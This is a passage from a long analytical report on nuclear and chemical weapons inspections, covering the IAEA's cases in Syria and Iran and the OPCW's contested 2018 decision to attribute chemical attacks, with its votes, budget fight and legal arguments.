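In 2024 the agency took samples at three related locations in Syria and found many particles of natural uranium at one of them. Some of these matched a step in turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), a Washington research group. Inspectors got unrestricted access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad that December and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted it. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports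 that in August 2026 the new government showed inspectors several tons of undeclared nuclear material that it had discovered.

The following month Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, confirmed that Assad's government had secretly built a nearly complete reactor able to produce material for weapons. The Board ended the 2011 finding by consensus, according to AFP's *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (2026). In a speech to the Board, Britain welcomed the decision but still wanted to know where the nuclear material had come from, and hoped that Syria would now accept a Protocol (Farrey (2026), *Syria*).

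The Board's 2011 judgement was therefore correct, even though it rested on one visit to a cleared site and on other governments' intelligence. The agency waited another fifteen years for the access it needed to confirm that judgement, and the access depended on a civil war in which the agency had no part.

### Iran gives access and takes it back

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran still followed the old 180-day rule, so it did not yet have to declare the plant. Inspectors then found that Iran had also spent many years doing nuclear work that it should have reported.

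Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed a Protocol on 18 December 2003. It applied the Protocol provisionally, without ratifying it, until February 2006, when the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council and Iran withdrew the extra access. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, then imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not.

Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and apply the Protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, five other powers and the EU, in return for relief from sanctions. It started applying the Protocol provisionally in January 2016. It also agreed to checks that no Protocol requires. Inspectors could monitor its uranium concentrate and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and visit Natanz every day.

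The deal also set a 24-day limit for settling disputes over access to undeclared places. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a dispute themselves. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The commission needed only five votes to decide, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had five, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit.

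The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran went on applying the Protocol for almost three more years, and inspectors used it in 2019 and 2020 to take samples at three places that Iran had never declared. They found uranium particles at all three. Iran had refused two of these visits for months, until the Board called on it to cooperate. The agency is still asking about the sites.

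Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021. Its parliament had ordered this in response to the American sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Iran had never ratified the Protocol, so it could withdraw the inspectors' extra access without formally leaving an agreement. It also ended the deal's additional checks and stopped sending early designs for new facilities. The agency insists that Iran has no right to stop sending those designs on its own. Ordinary inspections of declared plants continued, so the agency could still measure most of Iran's enriched uranium, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

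### The inspectors leave

Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) reports that on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain undeclared material and activities, the first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives a chronology of the following year.

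On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities but did not get into the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board asked for an account of Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

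Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and in September.

In June Iran and the United States signed an interim accord that opened 60 days of talks. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow inspections. Two days later Grossi, the IAEA chief, insisted that the accord could not work without them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The talks stalled.

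In September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China can veto any measure. The Council had already restored its earlier sanctions in 2025, under a veto-proof provision of the nuclear deal.

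The main worry is the uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began. If all of it was at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as a significant quantity. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025 and do not know where it is. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

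Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### Can a state under attack suspend inspections?

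The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that Iran's safeguards agreement stays in force "under any circumstances". Their joint September statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), which Farrey delivered to the IAEA Board, accepts that safety concerns have affected inspections. But it cites the agency's view that no technical or safety problem now keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. The four governments also argue that the Board had to report Iran to the Security Council, because the IAEA Statute requires a report after a finding of non-compliance. In their view, the Board had already shown patience by waiting more than a year.

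Iran replies that the attacks have made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, has said that nobody can give inspectors safe access to the damaged facilities. At the November 2026 Board meeting, he added that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but it wants the threats to end first. Its president has also tied inspections to a wider diplomatic settlement.

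Iran has a serious grievance: the IAEA's General Conference has declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, as Grossi reminded the Board on the first day of the bombing. But Grossi also maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, which requires it to report on damaged facilities and their material "without delay". Danger at a wrecked site could justify keeping people out for a time, but it does not explain why Iran has sent no written account of its uranium, or why inspectors cannot visit most of the sites that the 2025 strikes left undamaged.

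Iran may fear that anything it tells the agency will help the next attack. In a letter to the agency, it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that inspection data must stay confidential. The inspectors most need to know where the missing uranium is, which is also what an attacker would most want to know. The agency has measures to prevent leaks, but it cannot promise Iran that nobody will bomb a site after inspectors have confirmed what is there.

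The Board met again on 19 November 2026. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi had proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring the inspectors back, and told the Board that they had inspected only Bushehr in the previous three months.

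## How did the chemical weapons body win the power to name attackers?

The OPCW gained the power to name attackers in a single vote in June 2018. The decision was mainly about Syria and applied there even though Syria had voted against it. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, gained wider access one state at a time, as each government accepted an Additional Protocol.

### What happened, but not who did it

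Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, in the middle of a civil war, under a framework that Russia and the United States had worked out. Over the next year, according to the OPCW, a joint mission with the United Nations oversaw the removal of all of Syria's declared chemical weapons and their destruction abroad. It was less clear whether Syria had declared everything, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a team to question the government about gaps in its declaration.

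The convention's negotiators had not foreseen a case like this. Hart, in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, points out that the negotiators assumed a member government would control its own territory. They also expected members to handle suspected attacks through challenge inspections or the formal procedure for investigating alleged use.

Reports of chlorine attacks reached the OPCW in the spring of 2014. On 29 April its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced a Fact-Finding Mission instead of using either procedure. The mission was to establish whether anyone was using toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The OPCW says the mission's legal basis is the Director-General's general authority to uphold the convention's purpose, backed by decisions of the Executive Council and the Security Council and by Syria's acceptance. The mission had no mandate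 to say who was responsible.

Its investigators interview casualties, doctors and witnesses, collect blood and soil samples, and examine the remains of munitions when it is safe. They split the samples between laboratories that work independently of one another. An OPCW tally of 21 mission reports covers 74 alleged attacks. The mission concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 of them: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three.

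The limits of the mandate became plain after at least 86 people died in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The mission never reached the town. Its members attended autopsies in a neighbouring country, took samples from victims there and received samples that third parties had collected at the scene. They used DNA to link the samples from the town to people they had interviewed, who had tested positive for sarin. Samples that the Syrian government supplied also contained sarin, along with hexamine, a chemical Syria had used to make sarin in the programme it declared in 2013.

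Russia objected that nobody had followed the OPCW's normal rules for documenting who held the samples at each stage. That was a weakness, but the government's own samples also indicated sarin or a similar chemical. The mission concluded that this had killed the victims and that a rocket or bomb from the air had released it. It could not say whose aircraft was responsible.

### A second body to assign blame

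On 7 August 2015 the Security Council set up a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN, to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had found to be certain or likely. The vote was unanimous, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*, so Russia voted for it. The Mechanism had a three-member leadership panel and 23 staff in New York, The Hague and Damascus, according to a UN fact sheet, *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018).

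The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the armed group Islamic State for two. It found that government forces had used chlorine at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin on the same day in March 2015, and that the government was responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. It also found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard at Marea in August 2015 and at Umm Hawsh in September 2016.

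The Mechanism could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate. The 2016 renewal came so late that experienced staff left, and Uruguay later told the Council that the Mechanism had been unable to work for six months. By 2017 its findings had also divided the Council. In February, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have sanctioned Syria over those findings.

The United States proposed another one-year renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the Mechanism was due to report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia moved to postpone the meeting until 7 November but lost that vote by 8 to 4, with 3 abstentions. It then vetoed the renewal, which 11 of the Council's 15 members supported. According to the meeting record, the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Russian ambassador Vassily Nebenzia objected to voting before the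 report came out and said Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt. Britain's ambassador replied that linking the Mechanism's future to its conclusions was itself political.

Britain had the stronger argument in this exchange. If investigators need a government's vote to continue their work, and know it will read their report before voting, they have a reason not to blame its allies.

The report came out on 26 October and held Syria responsible. Russia disputed it and demanded substantial changes to how the Mechanism worked. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft, while a Russian-backed alternative got four of the nine votes it needed, according to Sanders-Zakre in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. UN News counted this as the tenth time Russia had moved to block Council action on Syria, in *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.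 The next day Russia also vetoed a Japanese proposal for 30 more days, and the Mechanism closed. China, which had joined the February veto, abstained on all three attempts to extend the mandate.

### Salisbury and the call for a special session

The Fact-Finding Mission carried on alone. In May and June 2018 it reported on further attacks, at Saraqib in February 2018 and at Ltamenah in March 2017, but no international body had the authority to say who was behind them. The mission was also still investigating the April 2018 attack on Douma.

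On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. An OPCW team sent to assist Britain confirmed the use of a nerve agent, which the British government identified as a Novichok. Russia denied any involvement. The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018), a Reuters report, describes the poisoning as one reason Britain pushed to strengthen the OPCW.

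A French-led coalition of 34 countries first called for a special session of the OPCW's Conference on 18 May, and Britain and its partners sent the formal request on 29 May. Any member may ask for a special session, but a third of the membership has to support the request. More than 64 states did so in early June, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). It was only the fourth such session in the organisation's 21 years. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela responded in a joint statement that they doubted the states behind the request cared about their commitments under the convention.

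Üzümcü openly supported a wider role for his organisation, much as Hans Blix had done at the IAEA. In a speech in Washington in June, he called the failure to assign responsibility for attacks a "major gap". Nebenzia said only an agreement in the Security Council could legitimately restore an attribution body. Russia could veto any such agreement, so in practice his position would have let Russia block the body for as long as it wished.

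Supporters of attribution had good reason to choose the Conference over the OPCW's Executive Council. The Executive Council has no vetoes, but it too had failed to agree on the Mechanism's findings against Syria, and its voting rule is much harder to satisfy when many members abstain.

### Two days in The Hague

Of the OPCW's 193 members, 152 took part in the session on 26 and 27 June. Members voted even on the agenda, which passed by 98 to 9. Britain had sent out its first draft on 13 June and then substantially revised it, according to the Berlin research institute SWP (2018). Thirty other states backed the revised version.

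Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British text, but none got more than 23 votes, and at least 76 states voted against each. Russia and China had submitted a competing draft but withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi. On the second day, in private session, the Conference adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi withdrew its draft.

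Some governments evidently disliked the British text but did not want Russia's partners to rewrite it, so the votes did not divide neatly between Russia's allies and opponents. The voting lists in OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) show that India voted against all five amendments and then against the decision itself. Uruguay also voted against every amendment, but it did not vote for the decision.

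Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the OPCW could now "point the finger" at those responsible. Georgy Kalamanov, who led the Russian delegation, compared the organisation to a sinking *Titanic*. Russia and Iran argued that the convention gave the OPCW no authority to assign blame for attacks.

### An order for Syria and an offer to everyone else

OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) treats Syria very differently from other members. For Syria, it orders that the Secretariat "shall put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks there. The Secretariat must do this by collecting and reporting all information that might be relevant to where the weapons came from. The wording presents attribution as tracing weapons, which is closer to an inspector's ordinary work than a criminal investigation is.

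The order lets the Secretariat investigate only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found definite or probable use of chemical weapons and on which the Mechanism has not issued a report. But the order covers future attacks as well as past ones and does not depend on Syria's consent. It also has no expiry date, so Russia cannot end it by blocking its renewal, as it did with the Mechanism.

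The findings go to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". The Secretariat must also preserve its information and share it with an investigative body that the UN General Assembly created in 2016, and with any other relevant UN investigation. Prosecutors might eventually use that material, but the decision gives the Secretariat no power to punish anyone. The team the Secretariat set up cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the convention (OPCW, 2026).

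Any other member state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory may ask the Director-General for technical expertise to identify those who were "perpetrators, organisers, sponsors or otherwise involved". He "can" provide this and may bring in outside experts. The decision asked him to present detailed proposals to the next regular Conference, in November.

This offer could help a government in Britain's position after Salisbury. The decision condemns the Salisbury attack but does not name an attacker or order an investigation, so Britain would have to ask for any help. The offer is of little use when a government attacks its own people, because that government has no reason to ask for help. Without the separate order on Syria, the decision would not have covered most of the attacks that had led to it.

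The text states a wider aim. It affirms that those behind any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified, and refers to "universal attribution of all chemical weapons attacks". But the only standing instruction to name attackers applies to Syria.

### Two thirds of what?

The British proposal needed a two-thirds majority, and abstentions did not count under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013). The proposal received 82 of the 106 votes counted, or 77%, and needed 71 to pass.

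The OPCW's report of the session does not give the number of abstentions, but SIPRI puts it at 26. Counting those states, 132 took a position and 62% of them supported the decision, less than two thirds.

| States included in the total | Total | Share in favour | Votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for or against | 106 | 77% | 71 |
| Voted or abstained | 132 | 62% | 88 |
| Took part in the session | 152 | 54% | 102 |
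| All OPCW members | 193 | 42% | 129 |

The Trench, a specialist website on chemical and biological weapons, gives 45 abstentions instead of 26, probably because it defines abstention differently. Of the 152 participants, 46 voted neither for nor against, and the higher figure may include nearly all of them. Some may have been unable to vote, since a member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues. With either figure, the proposal falls short of two thirds if abstentions count.

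The proposal therefore passed because abstentions were not counted as votes. With 82 votes in favour, it could survive up to 41 against, and it received 24. If 18 of the 26 states that SIPRI counted as abstaining had voted no, it would have failed.

The proposal might still have passed if abstentions had counted, because governments knew the voting rule and could plan around it. Under a different rule, Britain and its partners would have worked harder to win over undecided states, and some of those states might have picked a side. Britain and its partners might also have persuaded some of the 41 members that did not take part to vote. But well under half of the member states voted to give the inspectorate this new and controversial task, and opponents of the decision could point to that.

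### Paying for the investigators

The June decision gave the OPCW a new power but not the staff or money to use it. Members still had to approve a budget for 2019, so opponents had another chance to stop or delay the work. By then Üzümcü had completed his second term, and Fernando Arias of Spain had replaced him.

The Executive Council considered the budget first, in October. The meeting opened days after the Dutch government revealed that it had disrupted a Russian cyber operation against the OPCW. That April, Russian military intelligence officers had brought equipment for intercepting wireless traffic near the OPCW's headquarters, and the Dutch had escorted them out of the country. Arias told the Council that his staff had found no sign that information had been lost.

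The budget received 27 votes in the Council, one short of the 28 it needed, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. Of the members who voted for or against, 84% supported it. A Russian alternative received 6 votes, with 21 against and 13 abstentions.

The dispute moved to the full Conference on 19 and 20 November. China and Russia proposed that the Executive Council convene a working group, open to all members, to review how the OPCW should carry out the June decision. The website Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* describes this as an apparent attempt to obstruct the new investigators. India, which voted for the proposal, described the group's task more neutrally, as considering the various proposals for implementation (Embassy of India, The Hague, 2018, *India's two Explanations of Vote in the 23rd session*). There was some reason for a review, since the June text had left so much open, but it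 would also have let the decision's opponents help set the terms of the investigation and probably slow it down. The Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions.

Members usually approve the OPCW's budget by consensus, and this was the first time they had voted on it, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Iran and Russia proposed three amendments in the name of "zero nominal growth", meaning no increase in the budget, even for inflation. The one with the most support got 29 votes, with 85 against. The budget then passed by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions.

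The budget won 99 votes in the Conference, 79% of those cast. A month earlier, 84% had not been enough in the Council, which requires two thirds of all its members to vote in favour. Under that rule, the budget would have needed 129 votes in the Conference and would have failed.

The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2018) shows that the dispute was closely tied to attribution. Members agreed without a vote to set up a special fund for cybersecurity and the protection of buildings. A second fund, for the computer systems needed to carry out the June decision, passed by 94 votes to 26, with 23 abstentions. Russia warned that it might withhold part of its 2019 contribution unless the OPCW credited it with its share of unspent money from 2016.

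Some states that had voted against the June decision softened their position when the budget to pay for it came to a vote. Botswana and Vietnam voted for the budget, and India, the Philippines and Uganda abstained. Others, including Russia, China, Iran and South Africa, remained opposed.

The extra funding was modest. Al-Bab reported plans for a team of 10 to 12 investigators, supported by the OPCW's existing experts and inspectors, and cited Russian reports that put the extra cost at $2.4 million. The OPCW named it the Investigation and Identification Team, and it began work in June 2019, nineteen months after the Mechanism closed.

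## Was the 2018 vote lawful?

Russia denied that the Conference had the right to take the decision. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), made on the day of the vote, Kalamanov argued that no part of the OPCW has a mandate to say who violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Although the Conference is the main governing body, he argued, it can use only the powers the treaty gives it, so members could add attribution only by amending the treaty. He also argued that blaming a state is a matter for the UN Security Council, because only the Council may coerce states and attribution is an important part of that power. Finally, he objected that the decision placed obligations on states that they had not accepted when they signed the treaty.

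According to SIPRI, supporters answered that attribution already fell within the Convention's scope. In their favor, the Conference has to oversee the Convention and secure compliance with it, and it can hardly enforce a ban on using chemical weapons without knowing who used them. The decision also gave a task to the OPCW's own staff and imposed no new duties on governments. As in the dispute over the IAEA's state-level concept, the two sides disagreed about whether an existing text already allowed a new practice.

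### Does the Convention cover attribution?

Russia is right that no article of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives anyone at the OPCW the task of naming attackers. But some of the articles would be hard to apply if nobody there could do so. Under *Article VIII*, the Executive Council considers cases of non-compliance and can ask a state to fix the problem by a deadline. Under *Article XII*, the Conference can then suspend the rights of a state that fails to do so. If the violation is a chemical attack, neither body can act against a state without first deciding that it was responsible.

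The OPCW must refer grave cases to the UN with "relevant information and conclusions". Cuba cited this duty as a reason for the OPCW to remain "a purely technical Organisation", according to UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute. But the word "conclusions" implies that the OPCW will have made some judgement before it refers a case. Trapp also infers from the Convention's voting rules that the Executive Council can decide whether a state has broken the treaty.

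Supporters could also cite a more specific provision in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which binds members just as the convention's articles do. The part titled *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* requires inspectors to report anything they find, such as impurities in a sample, that "might serve to identify the origin" of the weapons used. The 2018 decision cites this provision and similarly defines the new task as reporting information about the weapons' origin.

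The paragraph only partly helps the supporters' case. It requires inspectors to pass on clues they happen to find, which is much less than running a permanent team to look for the culprit. It is also part of the formal procedure for investigating alleged use, and the OPCW had not used that procedure in Syria.

*The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) makes the fullest legal argument against the decision. It argues that the OPCW's verification work concerns the possession of chemical weapons, whereas attribution concerns a state's conduct in a conflict. That is a fair description of routine inspections, but the Verification Annex has a whole part on alleged use. The paper also argues that the OPCW did not think attribution essential during earlier chemical attacks, but its example is Iraq in the early 1990s, and the OPCW did not exist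 until 1997.

### What can the Conference ask its staff to do?

Both sides accept that the Conference has only the powers its members gave it. Orakhelashvili concedes that attribution may not be "inherently outside" the OPCW's competence, and that the Conference could arguably have set up its own attribution body. He objects mainly to the Conference giving the job to the Secretariat.

He argues that the Convention gives the Secretariat a modest role, mostly verification, advice and support. When the staff have doubts about a state's compliance that they cannot resolve with that state, they must refer those doubts to the Executive Council. In his view, the 2018 decision reverses this by sending the question back to the staff.

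The wording of Article VIII makes this objection hard to sustain. The article requires the Secretariat to carry out the functions that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives it and any that the Conference or the Executive Council has "delegated to it". The mention of delegated functions would add very little if the Conference could delegate only what the treaty had already assigned. The decision also does not bypass the Executive Council. Under the OPCW text, the Secretariat reports its findings to the Council, and the text recalls the Council's duty to consider cases of non-compliance.

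Orakhelashvili is more persuasive on the lack of safeguards. The decision sets no standard of proof and gives an accused state no way to appeal, and he doubts that a divided Conference could correct a mistaken finding. The staff could also in effect decide the case, because a report that names a country's air force leaves the Council little to judge except whether it believes the report. Trapp cites the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, who argues that inspectors should relate their facts to the suspected violation but need not predetermine the Council's judgement.

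### Powers the founders did not write down

International organisations often do things that their founding treaties do not mention. The classic case began in 1948, when assassins in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator. The UN asked its main court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harming its staff. The UN Charter did not mention such claims, but the ICJ held in its 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, that the UN could make them. The court reasoned that an organisation also has what lawyers call implied powers, which arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

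The ICJ took a similar approach in a 1962 opinion, after some governments had refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces, which the Charter does not mention either. Orakhelashvili reads the opinion as allowing a UN body to take on an unlisted task if it was the same general kind of work as its listed tasks. Peacekeeping qualified because the Charter lets UN bodies help settle disputes peacefully.

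In 1996 the ICJ held that implied powers do not let an international organisation move from its own field into another. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons in war. The ICJ declined to answer. It accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but said those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful.

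The 1996 opinion also distinguished whether members had voted correctly from whether they had the power to decide the matter at all. A decision outside an organisation's powers, which lawyers call *ultra vires*, stays outside them however large the majority. The 82 votes in The Hague therefore do not prove that the decision was lawful. Orakhelashvili also could not establish from the records whether the chair had observed the required 24-hour pause to seek consensus. The OPCW's press office told him only that members had followed all the rules. The session ran from the morning of 26 June to the evening of the 27th, so there was time for the pause.

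The limit set in 1996 is a weak objection to the 2018 decision, because chemical attacks are at the centre of the OPCW's field. The OPCW would be in the WHO's position if it tried to rule on nuclear weapons. Russia has a better argument in the word "essential" from the 1949 opinion, because the OPCW had worked for 21 years without naming attackers on its own authority. But the war in Syria had exposed a gap. Governments could read the Fact-Finding Mission's reports and decide for themselves who was responsible, but, as UNIDIR notes, the OPCW could not issue a collective finding based on them. Without one, it had little basis for imposing its own penalties.

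Supporters may not need the doctrine of implied powers, since the Convention expressly lets the Conference delegate functions to the Secretariat. The doctrine mainly helps them show that attribution was among the functions the Conference could delegate.

### Why Russia insisted on an amendment

If attribution needed an amendment, Russia could have stopped it alone by voting against it. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the members must first support holding an amendment conference. There, more than half of all members must vote for the change and none may vote against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it before it takes effect.

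An amendment needs votes in favour from at least 97 of the 193 members. The British proposal received 82, so it would have fallen 15 short even if none of the 24 opponents had voted.

There is an easier procedure for changing the annexes, but only on administrative or technical matters.

| Route | What it requires | Could Russia alone have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of the Conference | Two thirds of the votes for and against | No |
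| Amendment | Votes from more than half of all members, none against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour | Yes |
| Technical change to an annex | An Executive Council recommendation that no member opposes within 90 days, or otherwise a two-thirds vote in the Conference | No, but it could have forced a vote |

Members have used the technical route for real changes. In 1999 they added a paragraph to the Verification Annex, according to the OPCW's official edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 2019 they added several groups of nerve agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. In theory, a member could have proposed attribution as a change to the rules on investigating alleged use, which Article XV does not exclude from the technical route. But naming a government would have been very hard to present as a technical matter, and Russia could have disputed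 that too.

The unanimity rule assures governments that other members will not rewrite the treaty after they have joined. A majority could evade the rule by describing any new power as mere implementation. Ecuador, which did not vote for or against the decision, raised a similar concern and argued that members should take any decision that might amount to an amendment by consensus. That would protect dissenters, but it would also let any state block a decision simply by claiming that it was an amendment.

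Whether the decision needed an amendment depends partly on whether it created new duties, and it mostly did not. It demands that Syria stop using chemical weapons and declare all that it has, which the Convention already required. It does not order Syria to admit the new investigators.

Members do have to help pay for the investigators, however. Orakhelashvili concludes instead that their costs are not valid OPCW expenses, and also that members need not cooperate with the team or accept its findings. He says the 1962 peacekeeping dispute was different because the UN General Assembly had itself allocated money to those operations, whereas the OPCW's Conference gave its staff a "blank cheque". But the Conference voted in November 2018 for a budget that included the investigators, so the difference is smaller than he suggests.

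### Does blame belong to the Security Council?

The UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, a phrase the 2018 decision repeats. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force against a state. Russia's argument holds only if naming an attacker counts as part of that coercion.

Naming an attacker does not coerce anyone. Even Orakhelashvili, who thinks the OPCW encroached on the Security Council's role, accepts that a body for establishing responsibility is "not as such an enforcement action" and so not inherently reserved to the Security Council. Sanders-Zakre reports that Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, saw identifying attackers and acting against them as separate roles. In his account, the OPCW would send its technical findings to its Executive Council and the Security Council, which could then act against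 the attackers.

Orakhelashvili's practical objection is stronger. When the Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015, it required Syria to give investigators full access to the places, people and materials they considered relevant. The OPCW's Conference cannot impose a comparable duty, and he doubts that its investigators could achieve what the Mechanism was meant to do. Their evidence may therefore be weaker, but that does not make collecting it unlawful.

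The decision condemned attacks that the Mechanism had blamed on Syria, although the Security Council had taken no action on those findings. Kalamanov also objected that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a body it had not created. This objection applies more to the condemnation than to the decision's order to investigate other attacks.

Britain and its partners were certainly trying to get around Russia's veto. SWP notes that the British request for a special session specifically mentioned the veto, and several governments told the Conference that they wanted to replace the Mechanism. Venezuela worried that countries might next give other organisations the power to assign blame, or try to justify coercive measures without the Security Council's consent. However, moving a question to a body without a veto is lawful if that body has the power to deal with it.

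### What lawyers have concluded, and whether a court could decide

Legal opinion is divided. Orakhelashvili finds the decision ultra vires (beyond legal powers), mainly because it upsets the balance between the OPCW's own bodies. UNIDIR considers it valid unless a state formally disputes it, because members followed the Convention's rules. After the ICJ's 1996 opinion, however, following the voting rules cannot by itself make a decision lawful. *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria* (Sossai, 2019) examines the legal basis for reading the Convention as allowing attribution, and how the investigators might contribute to criminal prosecutions.

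Supporters of the decision have the better case on the text of the Convention, as long as the Secretariat's reports remain findings of fact for governments to judge. The decision would be much harder to defend if the reports automatically counted as rulings that a state had broken the treaty.

No court has to hear the dispute. Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the parties to negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and they can go to the ICJ only by mutual consent. Russia could not sue the OPCW there even if the OPCW agreed, because only states can be parties to ICJ cases. Russia would need another government willing to argue the other side.

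With the UN General Assembly's authorisation, the OPCW's Conference or Executive Council can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries great weight. If members treated the request as a matter of substance, opponents of the 2018 decision would need two thirds of the votes in the Conference or 28 of the 41 in the Executive Council. Their proposal for a working group in November 2018 won only 30 votes in the Conference. Supporters could also ask for an opinion, but they would risk losing a decision they already have.

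The Conference can also create a body to help settle disputes about the Convention, but the majority that took the decision would then control how members reviewed that decision. Opponents can still refuse to pay or cooperate. After governments withheld money for peacekeeping, the dispute reached the ICJ only because the General Assembly chose to ask for an opinion.

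## What have the chemical weapons investigators found, and what followed?

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team published five reports between April 2020 and January 2026, covering seven attacks in Syria. The team blamed the forces of Bashar al-Assad's government for six of them and Islamic State for the other. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights after the first report and restored them in 2026, after Assad had fallen.

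### How the team builds a case

The team chooses its cases from the attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or found likely, based on the severity of the attack, the chemical involved and the amount of reliable information available. When it asks governments for records and access, it cites a Convention clause on members' cooperation with the OPCW, but it cannot compel anyone to help. Assad's government ignored its requests and kept it out of Syria.

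Its latest investigation, into a chlorine attack on 1 October 2016 at Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province, illustrates its method. According to the OPCW (2026), the team worked on the case from March 2024 to December 2025 and reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. It also hired nine outside specialists, none of whom had investigated the attack before.

The investigators considered four explanations. An aircraft might have dropped the chemical, or someone might have released it in another way. The government's enemies might also have staged the attack, either by releasing a real chemical and planting a used cylinder, or by using no chemical and filming people pretending to be ill. Experts simulated over 40,000 trajectories to test how the cylinder could have ended up where it lay. Laboratories looked for the marks that chlorine leaves on corroded steel,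 paint and brass.

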